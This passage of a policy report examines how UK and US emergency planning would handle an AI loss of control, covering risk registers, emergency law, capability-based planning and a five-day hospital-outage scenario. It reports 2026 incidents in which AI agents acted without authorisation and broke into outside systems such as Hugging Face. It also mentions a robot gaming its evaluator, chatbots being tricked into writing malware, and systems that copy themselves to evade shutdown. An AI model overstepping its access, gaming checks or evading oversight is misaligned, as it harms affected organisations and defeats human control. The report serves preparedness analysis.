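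The results for the other risks are another reason for caution. Even with pragmatic measures, participants' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5% for each of the 24 risks. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 70%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks are probably correlated and participants were not asked about the combined chance. Still, with every average above 5%, some participants may have been reluctant to give any catastrophe a very low probability.

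Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period, but for a far worse outcome, around 800 million deaths. Those estimates would score one or two for likelihood. Officials could therefore justify almost any likelihood score except the highest, depending on whom they asked and how they defined catastrophe.

The study also does not provide the estimate that the register needs. The five-day scenario, with 120 deaths and a £3 billion loss, falls into the study's second-highest level of harm, which runs up to a million deaths, and the published averages for catastrophe exclude it. The study covers harm anywhere in the world, whereas the register is mainly about harm in the UK. The experts finished answering in November 2025, before any of the incidents described above. Another broad survey would be much less useful to officials than a smaller exercise in which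 participants scored one written scenario, for one country, over the period the register uses.

Until someone does that, an honest entry might score the five-day scenario at three for likelihood, with an uncertainty line from one to four. The entry would still be useful to planners, because the number of hospitals that need to work without computers is the same whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

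### Whether the incidents justify a separate entry

People who want a register entry for AI loss of control can argue that the best excuse for not writing one is gone, because officials now have real events to scale up, as they did with the 2024 software outage. There are detailed accounts of what the agents did without authorisation, how long they went unnoticed and what stopped them. AISI called the behaviour it saw "possible, sustained, and new". IST rates the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at level two on a scale from zero (normal operation) to five (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms for control). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and says that significant loss-of-control events are already happening. He uses the term more loosely than the international definition does, since people regained control each time without enormous cost.

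The incidents can also be read as ordinary security failures in which the intruder was an AI agent. AISI deliberately gave its tests an internet connection, while Anthropic's tests had one by mistake. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* attributes the July breach largely to system design, because a service that the agents had permission to use gave them an unintended way out. Brinsa objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it hides the people who gave the software its instructions and access. He cites the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who declined to treat AI agents as independent actors. AISI advised organisations to get the basics of cyber security right. If that is the remedy, the register's existing cyber entries may be enough.

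CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) as much as one of security. That seems right. Better containment would probably have prevented every incident described here, but it was necessary only because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

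Treating the 2026 incidents as cyber incidents is mostly adequate. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access, as it would have with a human hacker. The main difference was speed. The agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour, and a larger group of agents could leave defenders very little time to decide what to disconnect.

The cyber reading works less well for the five-day scenario, partly because scoring it would involve assessing hostile intent, and an agent that disables a hospital's network while trying to finish a repair has none. A department that relied on its cyber entry could follow the published method correctly and still leave this risk out of the estimate. Digital resilience failure avoids that problem because it covers accidents, but it is modelled on an outage in which nothing undid the repairs.

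## UK emergency planning for an AI loss of control

If the five-day scenario happened tomorrow, with uncontrolled AI agents in the networks of hospitals, a bank and a mobile phone operator, the government would have to respond whether or not its risk register listed such an event. Britain's general emergency system could deal with much of the damage. It is less prepared to find and stop the agents, and it is unclear who would lead that work.

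### From an assessed risk to a working plan

A risk's lead government department shares the work of planning and response with other bodies, because the British system leaves each emergency to the lowest level that can handle it. Councils and local emergency services handle most floods and fires. When an emergency needs several departments at once, ministers and officials meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. In 2025 the government merged the team that ran these meetings with the team responsible for long-term resilience to form the COBR Directorate.

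COBR often responds to emergencies. The Cabinet Office lists eight examples from the year to July 2026, including three storms, two terrorist attacks and a meningitis outbreak in Kent. None of the eight was a failure of computer systems.

The National Resilience Planning Assumptions connect the risk assessment to these arrangements. Broadly, they set out what the worst scenarios would demand of the country, such as how many casualties hospitals might have to treat or how long a region might go without power. In 2026 the government for the first time gave a dedicated team the job of looking for weaknesses in ("red-teaming") the National Capabilities Assessment, which checks the 23 response capabilities against those demands. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but it does not describe them in its progress report or say there whether any concerned AI.

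The assessment can only be as broad as the scenarios behind it. Without an AI scenario, hospitals are ready for loss of control only if another scenario has the same effects for at least as long. If planners assume that a cyber attack could leave hospitals without computers for a week, the hospitals would be ready for the five-day scenario, but not for a version in which the agents kept coming back for a month.

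Officials are also reviewing the method behind the classified assessment, partly so that they can assess several scenarios for each risk, and they plan to apply the results of the review starting in 2027. This could make it easier to add an AI scenario under digital resilience failure without creating a new entry.

### Who would notice and who would lead

In the five-day scenario, hospital IT staff would probably be the first to notice a problem, and they would have little reason to suspect AI. They would see locked accounts and changed settings, assume a cyber attack and call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC could connect their report with similar ones from the bank and the phone company. The best evidence of the cause would be in the software company's and the AI developer's records of what their agents did, but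 someone would have to check those records.

AI companies could take a while to detect an incident involving their own agents. OpenAI detected its agents' activity at Hugging Face six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that mandatory incident reports will have little effect unless companies also monitor agents while they run.

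AISI might give an earlier warning, because it tests new models before their release. But its access to the most important ones depends on the United States. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. By 12 October, AISI was testing Google's newest Gemini model. Even with full access to new models, AISI does not monitor agents at work inside a hospital's software supplier.

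In early 2026, DSIT, the technology department, was the obvious choice to lead, but the choice is now harder. The government has since abolished DSIT, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over its cyber security bill. A House of Commons committee's September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), addresses him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, leads a cross-government programme on cyber defence. It is unclear who now keeps DSIT's AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

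Several of these departments could reasonably claim to lead the response, and so could the health department, since many of the people harmed would be patients. The Cabinet Office would probably take charge once it was obvious that several sectors were in trouble, because it strengthened its role in whole-system emergencies after the Covid-19 Inquiry. The problem is the hours before that, when the hospital thinks it has a cyber attack, the bank thinks it has a software fault, and nobody has linked the two. According to the UK government's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*, a Government Cyber Unit coordinates the response to incidents across government departments, which do not include banks or phone companies.

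Naming a lead department in advance would take almost no effort. The Cabinet Office had promised new guidance for autumn 2026 on what it expects of lead departments, and it could name the lead there in a paragraph on AI agents.

### Who could order a developer or data centre to act

In practice the government would first ask the developer to stop the agents. A developer whose agents were disabling hospitals would normally want to stop them, and often it could, because many agents depend on a model that runs on the developer's servers and stop working when the developer blocks their requests. An order would be useful if the developer denied that its agents were responsible, or did not want to cut off thousands of other customers to stop a few agents. If the agents had copied a model to machines outside the developer's control, the developer's cooperation would not be enough, whether voluntary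 or ordered.

The UK's main emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and its first part covers local preparation. Emergency services, councils and health bodies must assess risks and make plans, while utilities and transport companies must cooperate and share information. AI developers are in neither group.

Under the second part, the government can make temporary laws called emergency regulations if three conditions hold:

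- An emergency is happening or is about to happen.
- The government urgently needs the regulations to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- Existing law is not effective enough, or relying on it would risk serious delay.

These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, such as banning an activity or requisitioning property, provided they are proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The powers are a last resort, and ministers did not use them during Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act.

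The five-day scenario would easily count as an emergency. The Act's definition covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting health services, communications or the supply of money, including events that begin outside the UK. Ministers could order a British data centre to disconnect the machines the agents were using, or the software company to hand over its records.

Ministers would have a weaker case for an order a few days earlier, when the agents were already out of control but no hospital had been affected. They would have to argue that serious damage was about to happen, and experts might well disagree. Yet an order would probably do the most good at that stage, before the agents had spread.

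Emergency regulations are also hard to enforce abroad. They can bind a data centre in Slough, but the largest AI developers are American and most of their computers are in the US. Enforcement there would depend on the company or the US government. The longest prison sentence for breaching an emergency regulation is three months. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan acknowledged the wider problem in an October speech, calling Britain's dependence on foreign technology a question of national security.

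The government is reviewing the Act. It has asked people who work in emergency planning for their views and is due to report in March 2027. The Cabinet Office says the review aims to find "targeted changes" and will consider whether mayors and regional authorities should have formal duties as responders. The review could also consider duties for AI developers and cloud companies, which might at least be given the lighter duty that utilities have to cooperate and share information. But ministers may be reluctant to add duties. In December 2025, after consulting on a stronger legal duty to work with charities in emergencies, they said they would look at options that did not need legislation.

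The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in autumn 2026, should help sooner with data centres. It tightens the cyber security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps when national security is at risk.

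The software company in the five-day scenario might well fall under these rules, but the developer of the model it used probably would not, unless it also ran a data centre in Britain. The 24-hour deadline is also long for this kind of incident, because a group of agents working at the rate seen in the Hugging Face breach would take almost 4,000 actions before the report was due.

In its September 2025 proposals on AI security incidents, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that a UK AI bill give the government powers over AI companies, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. During a crisis, the government could obtain information from the companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

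Standing powers of this kind would have a clear advantage over the 2004 Act, because officials could agree the procedure with companies and practise it beforehand, rather than draft regulations during an emergency. Restricting access would need care because a hospital might be using the same model for ordinary work. The restriction also would not affect copies on other machines. Some people in the industry object to more regulation, including Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who told Infosecurity Magazine that heavy-handed rules would make Britain less competitive. Her argument applies more strongly to permanent requirements than to powers that ministers could use only in a crisis.

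### Is planning for common consequences enough?

The government can reasonably say that it does not need a plan for every cause. The table applies this claim to the five-day scenario.

| Task | What existing plans offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients without computers | Plans for cyber attacks and outages | Little, unless the outage lasts longer than planners assumed |
| Keep responders in touch when phones fail | A resilient voice system covering 47 sites | Little for central government |
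| Find the agents | NCSC help with intrusions | How to tell an agent's actions from those of staff or a hacker |
| Contain them | Disconnecting affected networks | Who decides, and whether they can decide fast enough |
| Shut them down at the source | A request to the developer | Authority over the developer, especially abroad |
| Confirm that none remain | The usual checks after a cyber attack | Copies running on other organisations' machines |

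A recent attack gives the government's position some support. On 27 November 2026 hackers got into the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, and the department took some online services down as a precaution. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that regular payments continued and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited a "well-rehearsed plan". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* adds that there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. If so, a cyber plan worked against a faster attack than its writers may have expected. But the hackers seem to have used AI as a tool, so the attack did not test the department's response to AI agents that nobody could direct.

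The government has accepted that general planning falls short for the last four tasks in the table. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) says that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding to one would require new expertise and capabilities.

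Stopping the agents can also conflict with limiting the damage. To contain them, engineers may have to disconnect a hospital network that is still partly working, which would cause the outage that everyone else is trying to prevent. Someone has to weigh the harm to patients from disconnecting now against the chance that the agents will spread to more hospitals. A general outage plan helps managers cope after the computers go off, but it does not cover when to switch them off or whether the hospital, the NCSC or a minister should decide.

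The best argument for general planning is that it gives engineers time to respond. If hospitals can work on paper for a month, engineers have a month to find every copy of the agents. This is a good reason to fund backup phones and paper procedures first, since they help in almost any emergency. The argument holds only if the engineers eventually succeed, so it applies to bounded loss of control, not permanent loss.

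### Five scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 with help from AISI and DSIT, describes five scenarios for how AI could develop by 2030. Government departments can use them for planning. The scenarios are based on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

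The office first used this method in 2023, when it created its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the new edition, the office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from the use of AI.

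| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | Security and human control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly secure, and people stay involved in most tasks |
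| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | People are no longer involved in most tasks |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety in a race |

Take-Off comes closest to sudden loss of control, and Transformation Economy has some of the conditions for gradual loss of control. The office also concluded that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. A year earlier, the office had helped produce the Chronic Risks Analysis, which does not mention loss of control.

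The office does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios, so it avoids the hardest problem in compiling the register. It suggests using the scenarios to test policies against different futures and to support contingency planning. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can try out their own responses.

The scenarios are only a starting point for emergency planners, because they describe what the world might be like in 2030 rather than a particular emergency. To test a hospital plan, a health official would have to invent an incident that could happen in the Take-Off scenario. The office encourages departments to write more specific scenarios like this. It also supported the red-teaming of the National Capabilities Assessment. That would have been a natural place to try such scenarios, but the Cabinet Office's progress report does not mention their use.

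### A pilot of capability-based planning

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Their method starts from what would be useful across many possible emergencies, rather than from which emergency is most likely. Defence and flood planners have used similar methods for years. Earlier work on AI, such as the response plan for loss of control outlined at RAND, mostly covers one kind of danger in depth.

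The researchers chose four kinds of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber attacks. For each kind, they picked three features, each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This gave eight combinations for each kind of danger, or up to 32 scenarios in total. The pilot had 28, although one of its charts shows 29.

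They defined a capability as an action on a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. For each capability in each scenario, they asked five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be?
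- How much harm would using it cause?

The first three answers are yes or no, and the last two are on a three-point scale. A government chooses a rule and counts how many scenarios satisfy it. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a scenario counts if the capability is needed, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. The researchers did not combine the answers into one score.

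Loss of control was the most demanding danger. Some of its scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, whereas biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single missing capability could defeat the whole response. If each of 12 capabilities worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only about 28% of the time. This probably overstates the chance of failure, because responses tend to get worse by degrees rather than fail completely, but it shows why a partial set of capabilities could be much less useful than it appears.

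The pilot is also relevant to whether a cyber plan can substitute for an AI plan. The researchers measured the gap between what each kind of scenario required and what a government could improvise. They put it at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could meet more of the need.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before deciding how likely loss of control is. The exception was a stricter rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use ranked first with 32%. Coordination seems to help nearly everywhere but is not often decisive, so a government that improved only its coordination would still lack a way to stop the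 agents.

Mengesha and colleagues are not strongly confident in these results and call their set of ratings underpowered. They rated 13 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 364 of 1,820 possible pairs, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts, and they describe their answers as informed guesses in cases where no government has ever acted. They also assumed a generally competent government rather than examining what the UK actually has. They accept that another team would have chosen different scenarios. Their method also does not show when a government should act.

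Some of the researchers' choices probably also made loss of control look more demanding. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the most severe one. The figure of 12 comes from the most demanding scenarios, and they found about as much variation within each kind of danger as between kinds. Their criticism of the UK's national assessment is partly doubtful because it relies on the one in 100,000 limit, which the published method does not contain.

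Their practical advice does not depend much on the numbers. They recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and check which people in AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that such response networks formed during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic rather than before them.

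### The October pledges and what came after

On 12 October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's cyber defences, and announced several measures. The digital department, the NCSC and AISI will develop ways to contain and respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents. It will also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. It will use advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, after two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000.

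The press release describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, which is broader than the international definition. The broader description is more useful for reporting near misses, since these stop short of disaster, but officials would need a narrower one for an emergency plan.

Nuala Polo, UK public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not to AI companies.

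The wording of the announcement supports her. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Bill would be amended to deal with loss of control, but the promise in the press release was only to "explore" strengthening it. Work on responding to incidents can start without a new law. The lack of legislation matters more for reporting incidents, because the developer has the best records of what its agents did.

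Parliament could still change the Bill. According to Mondaq, the government has proposed 64 amendments, and Lord Tarassenko has proposed three related to giving AISI statutory powers. Lord Birt considers the Bill too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, and he wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding others. The government has so far rejected a single regulator.

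The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions brought more announcements. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. It warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement on human control in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. He also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had already added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

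The Prime Minister's Office also promised to amend the Bill to make the government review whether the new rules should cover its own services. As the Bill stood, the rules might not have applied to the department that hackers had just attacked. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. The new committee could decide who leads in an AI emergency, but the announcement did not name a lead or include any power to direct an AI developer.

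The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that on 2 December Narayan suggested people open a second bank account in case of further attacks. This is household planning for common consequences, because the second account would be equally useful whether a hacker, a faulty update or an AI agent had disabled the first.

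## The United States: catastrophic-risk law and federal AI planning

The United States has gone further than Britain in one respect. Since 2022 a federal law has required the government to assess risks that could set back civilisation or end it. The first assessment, published in 2024, had a chapter on AI, but its summary described response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI. Researchers at the institution that produced the assessment have since written about how to respond to a loss of control. The White House has asked officials to review how the government handles AI incidents, but it has not publicly given any agency the job of planning for a loss of control.

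### The Strategic National Risk Assessment

The closest American counterpart to the UK's classified assessment is the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led in 2011. A presidential directive had called for a national preparedness goal, so officials needed to know which emergencies the country should be able to handle. Most of the results are classified, but DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) describes the method and lists the 23 events that officials assessed: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack.

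Each event had to have a distinct beginning and end and an explicit connection to homeland security. These requirements ruled out chronic problems such as illegal immigration, as well as cancer and car accidents. They also ruled out long-term economic and social trends, although DHS thought future editions should include them. About half the events also had to cause a minimum amount of harm.

| Event | Minimum harm |
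|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Cyber attack with physical effects | One death or $100 million in losses |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Dam failure | One death |
| Armed assault or bombing | One death or injury |

DHS did not try to make these thresholds equivalent, and it refused to put a dollar value on a death. It set no minimum for some events because their psychological impact could make them national emergencies even with few casualties.

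Apollo Research's dividing line for bounded loss of control seems to be the $1 billion figure, adjusted for inflation. The same list sets a $100 million threshold for cyber attacks with physical effects, so Apollo could have used it to justify a line ten times lower.

Officials estimated how many times a year each event would happen, with a low and a high bound. They then estimated six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress, and environmental damage. They reported each kind separately, without a combined score.

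For AI loss of control, this would avoid the UK scales' choice between a two-year and a five-year period and their open-ended top band for deaths. Officials would still have to estimate a frequency. DHS warned that officials might have underrated unlikely but severe disasters, especially accidents, where they had relied on historical data.

The five-day scenario, with 120 deaths and a £3 billion loss, would easily exceed both cyber thresholds. But both cyber events are classed as attacks, and the four events classed as accidents are food contamination, chemical spills, dam failures and releases from nuclear reactors. An AI agent that disabled hospitals while trying to finish a repair would not clearly belong in either group.

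DHS (2015) later published updated findings and described the assessment as ongoing, but those findings appear to be the last public edition. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, published the method for a different exercise in its *2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* (2019). That exercise starts with the threats the country faces and works out how much capability the country would need to deal with them.

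The United States may yet get a national risk register like Britain's. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, ordering officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days. It was to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and the people who use it. It is unclear whether officials have finished the register. Read literally, that phrase excludes accidents caused by AI, which are neither natural nor malign, though officials could interpret it more broadly.

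A federal list would probably influence local planning less than the British one does. According to the OECD's case study of the United States, local authorities manage many risks themselves, with support from federal agencies, particularly for risks of national significance. A loss of control that spread through shared networks would be a risk of that kind, so federal planning matters more for it than for most floods.

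### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence law. The definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, are broad:

- *Existential risk* is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.
- *Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale.
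- A *catastrophic incident* is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things such as infrastructure, the economy or government.

A permanent loss of control that people survived would not be an existential risk under the first definition, but it would probably count under the second.

The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. The last example is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which covers an AI system released either accidentally or deliberately. The Act also requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, including those with a very low likelihood, whereas British officials discard highly unlikely variations before scoring.

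The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate the assessment with more than a dozen other government bodies. Their report to Congress must estimate the combined risk from all threats over the next 30 years and forecast whether it will rise or fall over the next ten. It must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

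A second set of duties concerns the response. DHS must add an annex on catastrophic incidents to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The annex has to explain how the government would meet civilians' basic needs and work with states, charities and allied countries. Its writers must make some bleak assumptions:

- The disaster has destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including power, communications, health care and water.
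- It has hit state and local governments equally hard or left them largely unable to function.
- The emergency is too big for state and local governments to handle under the ordinary disaster laws.
- The armed forces cannot help much, for example because they are fighting a war.

This is the most extreme form of planning for common consequences, and much of it would suit a severe AI emergency. But the annex is a strategy for looking after the population. The duty does not require anyone to plan how to find the AI system or shut it down. The Act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so DHS could not use it to order a developer to do anything.

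The U.S. Code also sets no deadline for DHS to write the annex. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline begins to run until DHS has written the annex, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

The law required the assessment by 23 December 2023, but the public report did not come out until 2024. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, described it soon afterwards as the first assessment under the Act. The Act requires one every ten years, so the next is not due until December 2033. PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, still has that interval. Ten years is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but it means the government could meet its legal duty on AI with an assessment that predates most of the AI systems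 now in use.

### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

DHS and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for DHS. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six subjects. DHS made AI one of the six, although the Act mentions emerging technologies without singling out AI in its examples. The table gives the assessment's conclusions about likelihood and evidence.

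| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, global devastation about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcanoes | About once every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen, limits on predicting when and where |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
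| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term forecasts, more doubt later |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The researchers chose not to make probabilities central to the assessment, for two reasons. For several of the hazards, above all AI, there was too little evidence to calculate a probability, and they expected that formal surveys of experts would not make up for the lack. They also thought a single number would hide important differences between an asteroid, which follows physical laws, and AI or nuclear weapons, where the risk depends on what people decide.

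Instead, they described each hazard as a chain of events, with possible causes, consequences and points for intervention. The consequences included deaths, damage to ecosystems, economies and governments, and a loss of people's control over their own lives. This method shows which links in the chain experts understand and which they don't. Planners can also test policies against the chain before experts agree on a probability.

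The researchers gave an estimate for nuclear war but not for AI, which looks a little inconsistent. The nuclear estimate, which ranges from negligible to over 80%, is hardly more useful to a planner than no estimate, but it shows how far apart the experts are. A similar range for AI would have done the same. In the researchers' defence, experts on nuclear war can draw on a history of near misses and known weapons effects, while in 2024 a figure for AI would have been mostly opinion. The Act's qualification about what is feasible and credible allowed the researchers to omit an estimate for AI.

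Much of the AI chapter explains why systems do things their makers did not intend. One cause is a goal that only approximates what people want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge whether it succeeded. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grabbing it. Other causes include training data that differ from real conditions, and attackers who tamper with the data or the instructions. Willis and colleagues added that such errors can be hard to find and correct after release, and that a system that copies itself and evades detection could be hard to shut down.

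They mainly saw AI as making other catastrophes more likely or worse. For instance, a leader might wrongly believe a nuclear attack had begun because of a faulty warning system, or someone might design a pathogen with a model's help. They recognised that AI might also disempower people, and their chart of the evidence plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks. But they found "simply inadequate evidence" that what AI adds to these dangers would lead to global catastrophe in the period they considered.

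Unlike the 2011 assessment, this one included slow disasters. According to the assessment, an asteroid might destroy civilisation quickly, while the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure might do so through harms that build up over a long time. The American law therefore allowed one document to cover both sudden and gradual loss of control, whereas the UK would need two.

### Response and recovery "not applicable"

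For each hazard, Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce its effects and recover from it. Their suggestions for preventing an AI catastrophe include developing safe systems and pausing development until safety protocols exist. Those for interrupting one include keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and keeping the ability to roll them back. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because of uncertainty about how events might unfold and end. They listed something under response and recovery for every other hazard, including supervolcanoes, which they knew of no credible way to prevent.

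Uncertainty about the cause should not stop governments from planning for consequences that many disasters share. The food stockpiles and arrangements to keep the government running that the researchers recommended for nuclear war would also help after many kinds of AI disaster. The Act's annex takes this approach by assuming that infrastructure has failed, whatever the cause.

The AI entry had to cover everything from existing chatbots to a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at everything, and no single recovery plan would suit them all. Omitting a recovery plan is also right for a permanent loss of control, but it is harder to defend for a bounded one.

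The assessment's general recommendations conflict somewhat on when to start planning for AI. One is to develop plans for hazards when adequate evidence supports the assessment, which would delay planning for AI. Another is to adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which would justify starting immediately.

### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 chapter is now out of date. Its examples of AI failure include a lawyer who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and users who tricked the chatbot into swearing or writing malicious software. In these cases a person had to act on what the system wrote, whereas the 2026 agents broke into outside companies' computers themselves.

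The incidents weaken the claim that there is little empirical evidence, at least for the early steps towards loss of control. The later steps still have no precedent, so Willis and colleagues' caution about the probability of a catastrophe is better supported than their view of response.

Other RAND researchers have recommended a different approach to response. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published in July, Jackson (2026) argued that disruptive and damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as agents spread through the economy. He wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. This is not an official change of position, since RAND's researchers write under their own names and do not have to agree with one another.

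The older view that AI amplifies existing threats is still common in Washington, and it is still partly right. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing book for US policymakers, begins its account of the dangers with cyber attacks, manipulated information and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, all of which existed before AI.

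### Detection, escalation and containment

A few researchers had begun to study the federal response before the 2026 incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and others, examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats to national security. It drew on counter-terrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for events whose timing and form they can't predict. It considered three scenarios: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals such a system, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

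A single AI emergency plan might not be enough for all three scenarios, because the first signs of each could appear in different places. A company's security staff or an intelligence agency might be the first to detect a theft, while the first sign of a biological attack could be patients in a hospital. In a loss of control, the developer may hold the only useful evidence and may not be looking for it. An agency that waited for the usual reports could be well prepared for the first two scenarios but learn of a loss of control only after people had been harmed.

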